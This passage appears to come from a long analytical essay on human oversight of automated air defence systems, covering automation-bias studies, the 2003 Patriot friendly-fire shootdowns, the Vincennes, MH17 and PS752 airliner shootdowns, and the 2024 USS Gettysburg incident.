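Only the lesson about automation bias reliably reduced these errors, by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Students who had the lesson still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. The on-screen prompt had no effect. None of the remedies reduced errors of omission, although the lesson had told students to watch the instruments without waiting for an alert. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from the wider literature that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are consistent if training can weaken the bias but not remove it.

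**Second reviewers.** Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The test was somewhat unfair to second reviewers, because the second student was also doing multiplication problems and saw the same screen. But many control rooms would probably also use a busy colleague looking at the same display. Even two fully independent reviewers would achieve little if both checked badly. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, each reviewer would catch a tenth of the errors, so about four of the five errors would get past both. A second reviewer is more useful if they have separate evidence, such as another camera, and don't know what the first reviewer decided.

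Requiring operators to justify each approval is meant to make them feel accountable for it. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Under time pressure, operators are likely to fill a required text box with stock phrases. It would be better to ask them for something the machine's output doesn't contain, such as what they saw in the video that rules out a civilian vehicle.

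An explanation helps if the operator can test it. Given "Tank, because of the gun barrel here", the operator can look at that part of the picture and may see that the barrel is a drainpipe. "Tank, 94 per cent match" gives the operator nothing to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review for the finding that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the same review, the most effective designs encourage users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Asking operators to identify the object before they see the machine's answer would do this, but a crew under missile attack doesn't have the time.

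**Planted errors.** A supervisor can insert false recommendations among the real ones and count how many the operator stops. With 20 planted errors, the operator in the example would catch about two, which would show that the human check was weak before a real mistake did. Planted errors may also keep operators alert, since people monitor a machine better when its accuracy varies. The method is dangerous with live weapons because the system has to block every planted target even if the operator approves it, and an operator who expects a drill may hesitate over a real threat. Operators may also learn to recognise planted errors while still missing the machine's real ones.

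Periodically handing the task back to the operator is an established way to prevent complacency, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates how people monitor machines. This practice should also preserve the operator's skill. For example, an air defence crew could classify some tracks by hand on a quiet watch and compare its answers with the computer's.

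## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Patriot batteries with soldiers at the consoles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 within eleven days, killing three aircrew.

A Patriot battery consists of a radar and several launchers, which two operators control from a truck-mounted cabin. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In automatic mode the operators can only veto an engagement, which they can still do after launch by aborting the missile in flight. In 2003 the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

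### The Tornado, from radar track to launch

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry, puts the shootdown at 23.48 GMT on 22 March, or 02.48 on 23 March in Kuwait. Some secondary accounts give the wrong date, including Bode and Watts, who give 24 March.

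A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The pilot had just begun his descent, and the jet's flight profile now met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew saw the symbol for one coming directly at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew launched in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and their missile hit the jet at 17,938 feet, killing both men instantly.

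The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be counted from different moments, but neither source explains how the time was measured. The board's figure is probably more reliable, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. Hawley mentions his figure in passing while discussing ballistic missiles.

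The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the crew could probably have avoided shooting it down by holding their fire a little longer, even without recognising it as a British jet. But if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have got them killed, and the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The training had also concentrated on recognising generic threats, and covered little about Iraq's own weapons or how to spot false alarms.

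### Why the computer took a jet for a missile

Programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, so the target profile was very broad. The board thought it should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Bode and Watts point out that a system with a narrower profile may miss a real missile that flies a little slower or from a different angle than expected. But here the extra breadth protected against missiles that Iraq was not known to have, while coalition aircraft were flying overhead every day.

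A working IFF reply would have prevented the launch. The board found that the navigator had checked the switches at the right times and had not disabled the equipment, contrary to early news reports that blamed the dead airmen for not switching it on. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the encrypted signal, called Mode 4, before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during the mission. Procedures existed for flying home with a broken IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew about the fault.

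All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor. Loading the codes might not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure could have stopped both signals.

The battery was also nearly cut off, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked alone, not that its weapons selected their own targets. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF if they had seen the wider air picture.

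US Central Command, which directed the war, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. As an RAF inquiry, the board had some reason to look for faults elsewhere, but it also criticised the Tornado's equipment, its route planning and the misleading instructions given to aircrew.

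The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. In a 2003 briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also acknowledged that earlier tests in the region had positively identified too few aircraft. The briefing recommended running Patriot manually and avoiding the use of lone batteries.

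### How an order to get ready fired at the F-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before each launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready status. Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of the human failures behind both shootdowns.

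On 2 April two F-18s were flying back from the Karbala area of central Iraq to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One battery mistook an F-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. But batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

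The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post reports that the centre ordered the launch, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the inquiry as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's account better. If he is right, a precaution intended to add a human decision allowed the director to trigger a launch without realising it.

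Accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the batteries had misidentified the aircraft. Hawley writes that interference between radars had produced a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor, which uses its own seeker as it closes in, found the F-18 instead. If the track belonged to the jet, its speed could have given operators a reason to veto the engagement. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, describes a tab on the console that would have shown whether the target was as fast as a missile, but the interceptors had launched before anyone could check it. If the track was false, that check might have supported the error.

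An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. The board thought there was enough evidence to abort, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Crews held their fire on two other occasions. Riggs's sources told him that a battery about 100 miles further south saw the second F-18 reclassified as a ballistic missile on its screens. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers had more time because they were further back, and they waited to examine the flight data. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's aircraft saw fifteen missiles on its screens at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Most of these sources are unnamed, and none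 of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the details are hard to verify. If the account is accurate, the first crew was able to veto the launch because it had time, and the second because it had just learned that the system could be wrong.

### An automatic mode built for nuclear war

Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone had approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer largely controlled it. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, which would have faced few ambiguous objects and operated in a war where almost any risk was acceptable. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets and drones.

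The transplanted mode was mostly all-or-nothing. Hawley found few "decision leverage points", places where operators could influence the computer's logic during an engagement. They could let the process run or stop it, but they had little ability to adjust it, for example by making the system treat one doubtful track more cautiously. He also calls the software "brittle" because it could not reliably handle unusual cases. Operators had to handle those cases, if they had the time and expertise.

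The Army initially recognised the danger. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance was not to use its automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles left too little time to do otherwise. The Army regarded the result as a triumph, although analysts later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley warned in a paper about relying on automatic mode, but it had no effect. Twelve years later, a senior technical specialist on the Army's 2003 investigation read the paper and told him it had "predicted everything that happened".

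### Why the crews trusted the system

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months reading the inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. It concluded that the soldiers had done what the Army taught them, and traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier.

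Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers looked for technical solutions, including more artificial intelligence, but little information about the fault reached training or operating procedures, so crews kept supervising the system without an explanation of its main weakness. Bode and Watts, drawing on another of Hawley's studies, report that the Army repeatedly claimed a "technical fix" was coming soon.

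Crews had further warnings in the weeks before the invasion. Riggs was in a battalion operations centre in Kuwait when soldiers saw what looked like an incoming missile on their screens and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missiles before the war, and the Army later admitted in an internal report that this information had not reached the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

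After 1991 the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, according to a book by Paul Scharre that Bode and Watts cite. Crews practised set drills and passed if they carried out the steps correctly, which taught them little about when to doubt the computer. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

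US rules already required "positive human control" of such systems. In Hawley's experience, officials considered this requirement met even when there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. That goes slightly too far for the 2003 crews, some of whom reportedly refused to fire, but it describes the F-18 launch well, because the person who gave the order did not intend what it did.

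Hawley had warned the Army for years and so had a stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same view in a separate inquiry, whose full report is classified. The board said that the largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. It also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared information far less well than planners had assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".

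### What two out of eleven can show

US Patriot units made eleven engagements in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The Army called that rate unacceptable. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a news item on an investigation by the television programme 60 Minutes, counts three attacks on friendly targets in twelve uses, or 25 per cent. The third may be an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery, thinking it was Iraqi. No Patriot hit an aircraft in that incident.

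The 18 per cent is how often the target was friendly when a US Patriot fired. It does not measure how dangerous Patriot was to a friendly aircraft flying past. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot units in the millions. That estimate seems to assume that each of about 60 units might have seen every flight. This would give 2.46 million sightings, which is certainly too high.

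| Counted against | Number | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot engagements | 11 | 2, or 18 per cent |
| Coalition flights | about 41,000 | 2, or one in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft | up to 2.46 million | 2, or one in 1.23 million |

The rate also depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. Suppose Iraq had launched 900 ballistic missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and still shot down two friendly aircraft. The share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft would have fallen from 18 per cent to 0.2 per cent, even with the same software, crews and number of deaths. Chance matters too, because there were only eleven engagements. If they are treated as a random sample, two out of eleven is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

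The most useful figure for judging the operators would be how often Patriot displayed a friendly aircraft or a phantom as a missile and the crew declined to fire. Riggs mentions hundreds of false missile tracks. Crews that fired on two out of 300 would have rejected more than 99 per cent, while crews that fired on two out of four would have rejected only half. Neither the British nor the American public summary gives the number of times crews declined to fire, and a count of engagements leaves out every successful veto.

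The shootdowns were unacceptable even though the system did its main job, engaging all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The rate of shootdowns per flight was very low, but that is not very reassuring when an air force flies tens of thousands of missions. The Defense Science Board drew the same conclusion, and wanted safe return corridors for aircraft as well as a repaired IFF.

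### Repairs, and tests that went wrong again

Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the military should have stood the system down until it knew why it was hitting aircraft. The Air Force went almost that far after Patriot shot down the F-18, denying Patriot units the authority to fire, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. According to Hawley, this restriction took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot launched nothing more during the war, and there were no further ballistic missiles to stop, so the restriction protected aircraft while its effect on missile defence went untested. It was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

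The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When Weapon Safe is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This fixes the fault behind the F-18 launch, because making a launcher ready no longer amounts to permission to fire, but it doesn't give operators better evidence for deciding whether to consent.

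A new software version, tested in 2006, was meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. The Army also tried out a coordination centre that would give more people a wider view of the airspace and take firing decisions away from the two soldiers in the battery's cabin. Hawley's team warned beforehand that the test crews were completing their training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews' poor preparation makes it hard to judge the software from this test, but the results are strong evidence that training was still inadequate. Army evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software barely addressed this problem.

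Training did change in some ways. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to query the computer's classification, and the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. Hawley's team demonstrated a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases, with good results. Units were then able to get the extra training equipment, but the new way of teaching, which the team considered the most important part, received little follow-up. In 2017 Hawley reported that training was not substantially longer than before, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in software tests, especially when events departed from the script. Soldiers also still moved to other posts before they were truly proficient at the console.

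## Airliner shootdowns and the wider air defence record

The Patriot crews of 2003 acted on a computer's mistake, but the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, had accurate data on their consoles when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Missiles from Russian-made systems destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020, killing 176. Bode and Watts base much of their argument about human control on these three cases and the Patriot. How well the cases support that argument depends on how much time each crew had, which mode the system was in, what the crew knew, how well prepared they were, and whether a person or a machine made the error.

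### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links a long-range radar to computers that track objects and control the ship's weapons. US warships were protecting tankers in the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987, the captain of another US warship, the USS Stark, watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without engaging it. The jet then fired two missiles, killing 37 of his sailors. After that, Washington gave captains more freedom to shoot first. On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used.

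Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of a possible attacker with roughly four minutes left, which is the figure often quoted. He spent most of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun, and General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers in practice had less than a minute to decide. Bode and Watts also arrive at four minutes, but they do so by dating the decision to 10.51 local time, three minutes earlier than the inquiry does.

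A person ordered the launch. Only Rogers and his tactical action officer had authority to release weapons, and the ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. Rogers had permission to shoot when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited because the ship had picked up no radar signals that marked it as an attacker. He fired when it was about nine miles away. He seems to have really deliberated, though mostly on the basis of false information.

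| What the captain heard | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter | The airliner sent only an ordinary transponder code, not the military one |
| It was descending towards the ship | It climbed steadily to about 13,500 feet |
| It had veered off its route into an attack position | It was three or four miles from the centre of an air corridor 20 miles wide |
| It had not answered repeated warnings | True |

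The F-14 label came from a military transponder code that an operator read only once, early in the flight. The range his equipment queried did not follow the aircraft he had selected, so unless he adjusted it by hand, he was still querying the airfield after the airliner had left. Investigators thought he might have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground.

The altitude error came later, in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, when a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending. By the end he was reportedly yelling. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had the same figures in front of him but passed on the report without looking at them. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. He trusted his colleagues rather than the computer,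 so automation bias does not explain his mistake.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive because so many other signs seemed to point to an attack. Crist wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe first repeated the crew's version in public, announcing that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. Investigators corrected him from the ship's data tapes. Bode and Watts write in one line that the instruments correctly showed a descent, but this is a slip, since their account of the incident elsewhere agrees with the tapes.

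### The changed track number

Bode and Watts attribute the altitude error to the way Aegis displayed its information. The system first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 to match the designation used by a nearby frigate, the USS Sides. The number 4474 went to a US Navy A-6 landing on an aircraft carrier. Rogers did not know about the change, and anyone who called up 4474 after it would have seen the A-6 descending.

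Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested a different cause, which they called "scenario fulfillment". A man who is certain that a fighter is attacking may reject data that doesn't fit and sincerely report what he expects to see. If the track number misled the crew, someone read a display correctly but for the wrong aircraft, and engineers could fix the fault. But if stress led the crew to see what they expected, a clearer number might not have helped. The tapes can't fully settle which explanation is right, because investigators could not extract what Rogers and his senior officers had called up on their displays.

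The Sides had no Aegis system but received the same radar data over a link. Its captain did not fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft", and his specialists identified its commercial transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched. The data were therefore good enough for a correct judgement. The Sides was about 18 nautical miles away and out of the gunfight, and the airliner was heading for the Vincennes, so the crew of the Sides had less to fear and less to do. That could explain the two captains' different decisions even if Aegis played no part.

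### How the Navy changed Aegis

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that investigators had faulted the operators and cleared the system. Crowe's published verdict was similar. He wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. He nevertheless recommended changing the displays so that the captain could separate vital information from the rest without looking back and forth between them, and perhaps so that the large screens showed whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

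These recommendations qualify the verdict, because a system can work as designed and still be poorly suited to a captain with a minute to decide. Crist's review also found a weakness in how the crew was organised. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to a new post beside him, and the replacement was inexperienced, which removed a check on the reports reaching the captain. The crew had never been in combat before that day.

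The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to modify the displays and test Aegis operators psychologically. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, nobody was disciplined, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, directed Crist to withdraw an administrative censure. Bode and Watts describe a later seven-year research project that led to changes in the Aegis consoles to remove obvious sources of error. They also cite specialists who doubted whether even the best crew could handle so much data under stress.

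### Malaysia Airlines 17: a launcher on its own

A Buk battery normally has a radar vehicle, a command vehicle and one or more launchers. The launcher that destroyed Flight 17 on 17 July 2014 was apparently working alone in a field outside Snizhne, in territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Its crew would have had no link to civilian air traffic control and may have known little except that something was flying at 33,000 feet. Experts suspect that older Buks could not reliably tell an airliner from a military aircraft, because their designers planned for open war against NATO.

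The crew also had reason to expect a military target. Ukraine had lost more than ten military aircraft over the region in the previous four weeks. Its authorities had nevertheless left the airspace open, and almost every airline kept using it.

Bode and Watts could not establish which mode the launcher was in. They say it may have been automatic or semi-automatic, and quote Steve Zaloga, a specialist in Russian weapons, who said that "it's all automatic after the launch starts". Zaloga was describing what happens after someone begins an engagement, so a person could still have chosen the airliner. The crew must have had some training, since operating a Buk properly takes three people with at least a month's instruction, but the quality of that training is uncertain.

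They give no figure for the time available either. An airliner at cruising height posed no immediate danger to the launcher, so the crew could probably have let it pass. If so, the crew did not face the pressure of an incoming missile, which is central to Grut's argument about the veto.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752: ten seconds and a dead line

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian Tor-M1 launched two missiles at a Boeing 737. Iranian air defences were on their highest alert, and headquarters had repeatedly warned crews that cruise missiles were on the way. The Tor-M1 is a stand-alone vehicle with a short-range radar, and its operator seems to have had no information about the wider air traffic over Tehran.

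General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. According to the Iranian account, the operator tried to get permission to fire but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic, and had about ten seconds to decide. One expert whom Bode and Watts cite thought the aircraft's speed, height and position in a civilian corridor should have ruled out a cruise missile. Others suspected that the crew was frightened and badly trained, though they had no direct evidence of its training.

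Bode and Watts consider it unclear whether the system was in manual or automatic mode, but they think the official account suggests manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer would not have classified it as one. However, they also quote a description of the Tor-M1's automatic mode in which it targets every object that does not identify itself as friendly, which could include an airliner even if it did not resemble a missile. The attempt to get permission is better evidence of manual mode because it implies that a person was making the decision, although that detail comes from the force that fired.

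### The three cases compared

| | Iran Air 655 | Malaysia Airlines 17 | Ukraine International 752 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About seven minutes for the ship, four for the captain | Unclear | About ten seconds, by the Iranian account |
| Mode | A person ordered the launch | Unclear | Probably manual |
| Information | Right on the consoles, wrong in the reports to the captain | Probably little more than a radar track | A lone radar and warnings of cruise missiles |
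| Training | Mostly qualified, but new to combat | Some, of uncertain quality | Uncertain |
| Error | People misidentified the aircraft; the consoles may have misled them | Probably misidentification by the crew | Probably misidentification by the operator |

The Vincennes crew had about forty times as long to decide as the Iranian operator, so a lack of time cannot fully explain the shootdowns. There is no good evidence that a machine chose the target by itself in any of the three shootdowns. The crews all had a poor idea of what they were looking at and strongly expected an enemy.

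### A catalogue of 28 systems

Alongside these cases, Bode and Watts catalogue 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in systems, eleven defend a wider area and six defend against ballistic missiles. The United States and Russia developed twelve of the 28. Each entry covers the system's history, range, targets, upgrades and automated functions and, where Bode and Watts could find them, its response time and the number of objects it can track. They deliberately included Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which campaigners had called unproblematic, as well as systems involved in the airliner disasters.

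The catalogue describes gaps in its open sources. Manufacturers and ministries rarely publicise failed tests, and they use the word "autonomous" in different senses. The catalogue omits some systems, such as Russia's A-135 missile defence, because so little information was available. Rules of engagement are also mostly secret, so it is hard to know whether crews use a system's automatic mode, and some may seldom or never do so. The catalogue can therefore show what many systems can do, but not how often a person approves, rejects or ignores an engagement.

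The catalogue's entries also describe different versions of the weapons from those in the case studies. The Buk entry covers the Buk-M2, but the Dutch Safety Board concluded that only earlier variants could have destroyed Flight 17. The Aegis entry covers the version for ballistic missile defence, a capability that dates from 2005, long after the Vincennes incident. Evidence about automation in the newer models does not necessarily apply to the older ones that the crews operated.

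### Minimal but impossibly complex

Bode and Watts conclude from the catalogue and the incidents that operators now have a role that is minimal but "impossibly complex". The computer detects, tracks and ranks targets, so the operator is left only to watch and perhaps approve, but must catch the computer's rare mistakes within seconds.

They call the resulting control "meaningless" in two senses. It lacks significance in a particular engagement if the system's speed, the complexity of its tasks and the demands on the operator prevent deliberation. It has also come to mean less over time, as successive upgrades have moved work from people to machines. Someone could accept that a given crew had no real control and still doubt that crews have less control now than in 1988.

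Their most ambitious claim is that armed forces, by operating these systems for decades, have created an unspoken norm among states that a greatly reduced human role is acceptable. If so, diplomats in Geneva may agree on a demanding standard of human control when military practice has already established a weaker one.

Since 1987, American law has prohibited ballistic missile defences from using lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The law has never defined what counts as such a decision, and Hawley judged that it had hardly affected how the Army developed or used its systems.

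### Testing the inference

The cases are a poor sample for judging how well operators usually perform. Bode and Watts chose them because they ended in disaster, which is reasonable for studying how control fails but cannot show how often it fails. The sample leaves out successful interceptions and occasions when a crew saw a doubtful track and held its fire. The Patriot record has the same gap. A fairer test would examine near misses and ordinary engagements in the same way, but armed forces would have to release their logs.

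The study also leaves out cases where operators failed to fire on a real threat. It mentions the Stark only as background to the Vincennes, although the Stark's captain had an hour, held his fire and lost 37 sailors. Judging operators only by wrongful shootdowns would count his decision as a success.

The evidence for blaming automation is also weaker for the airliner shootdowns than for the Patriot. The Vincennes crew acted contrary to correct data, and a person probably fired on Flight 752. Bode and Watts regard the incidents they study as representative of others, including the destruction of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot down that airliner without an automatic air defence system choosing the target. People under strain have misidentified airliners both with and without automated systems.

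Bode and Watts anticipate part of this objection. They argue that "human error" is a convenient label because it blames whoever sat at the console and draws attention away from designers and commanders. The range setting and the changed track number on the Vincennes support their argument, since both were features of the equipment that could easily mislead a busy crew. But their explanation is so broad that it is hard to see what would count against it. They cite both the Patriot crews' excessive trust in a computer and the Vincennes crew's failure to heed one as evidence that human-machine interaction is too complex.

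Three airliner shootdowns and a catalogue of system features are not enough to show that operators' control has declined over time. In the oldest case, the captain weighed the decision for some minutes and made it himself. In the most recent, the operator had seconds but was probably also firing manually. The catalogue does document upgrades that automate more of the work, such as new algorithms that reportedly helped the Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun, detect targets and switch between them faster. But showing that operators now exercise less judgement in each engagement would require observing crews before and after such an upgrade.

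Decades of uncontroversial use of air defence systems could mean that governments have lowered their standard for human control, or that they accept automatic fire only against incoming missiles. After the failures of 1988 and 2003, American forces redesigned consoles and restricted Patriot's authority to fire, so they evidently did not consider everything that had happened appropriate. Bode and Watts reply that such changes were tactical and never led to a fundamental reconsideration of automation, which is a fair description of the American record. The evidence is stronger that governments have tolerated weak control than that they have come to think it sufficient.

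### Would more automation have helped?

Relying on the computer's own rule might have prevented the Vincennes shootdown. The rule automatically labelled unknown aircraft as assumed enemies if they were above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 knots or more, and the airliner was far lower and slower. People had written the standing instruction to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", which Crist afterwards ordered his staff to correct. Automation might also have spared the airliner that Iran shot down, if Bode and Watts are right that no computer would have mistaken it for a cruise missile.

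The Patriot and Buk cases suggest the opposite. Patriot's computer mistook a jet for a missile, and the Buk, which can't distinguish airliners from military transports, would have been no safer firing without a crew. Whether automation prevents an error depends on how well its target profile separates the relevant objects, and a profile that works over one sea may fail elsewhere.

Bode and Watts answer that further automation is neither desirable nor inevitable. They argue that upgrades have made operators' difficulties worse, and that engineers cannot test a complex system in every combination of circumstances. Better training is necessary but will not remove the problem. They want operators to have sources of information beyond the system's output so that they can check its recommendations. Bode's work with Huelss, discussed earlier, likewise treats the technology's course as something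 governments choose.

This is a stronger argument against letting the machine decide to fire than against letting it inform the person who decides. The display Crowe suggested would have added useful automation. A computer that announced "climbing, civilian code, inside airway" would have contradicted the shouted reports on the Vincennes and left the decision with Rogers.

A computer could also block fire at any track that behaves like an airliner. In peacetime such a block would probably save lives. In war an enemy could exploit it, and Crowe pointed out that an attacker might fly in an air corridor or use a civilian transponder code to cause confusion. Navies would want a way to override the block, so the decision would return to a captain with only a minute to make it. But the captain would then have to override an explicit warning, which is harder to do by accident than acting on a false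 report.

### The USS Gettysburg

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Task & Purpose. The cruiser destroyed one jet, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three contributing causes. The cruiser had too few opportunities to train with the rest of the group, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when they think a colleague is making a mistake. The full 152-page investigation also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports.

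Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists technical failures in the systems that should have told the crew which aircraft were friendly. These were IFF, the ship's radar, the radar of an airborne early-warning aircraft and Link 16, the data link that the ships and aircraft use to share tactical information. The group had spent hours fighting off drones and missiles launched from Yemen. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", and word of a possible friendly-fire incident was spreading through command channels while the ship could still fire.

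This resembles the Vincennes shootdown in one important respect. In 1988 one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label. More than three decades of work on the consoles was not enough by itself to produce a crew that would challenge a wrong identification in time. The error also followed hours of defence, and much routine work of this kind goes uncounted. The summary findings do not specify how much of the identification the computer did or in which mode the ship fired, so they are better evidence about training and teamwork than about automation.

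### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

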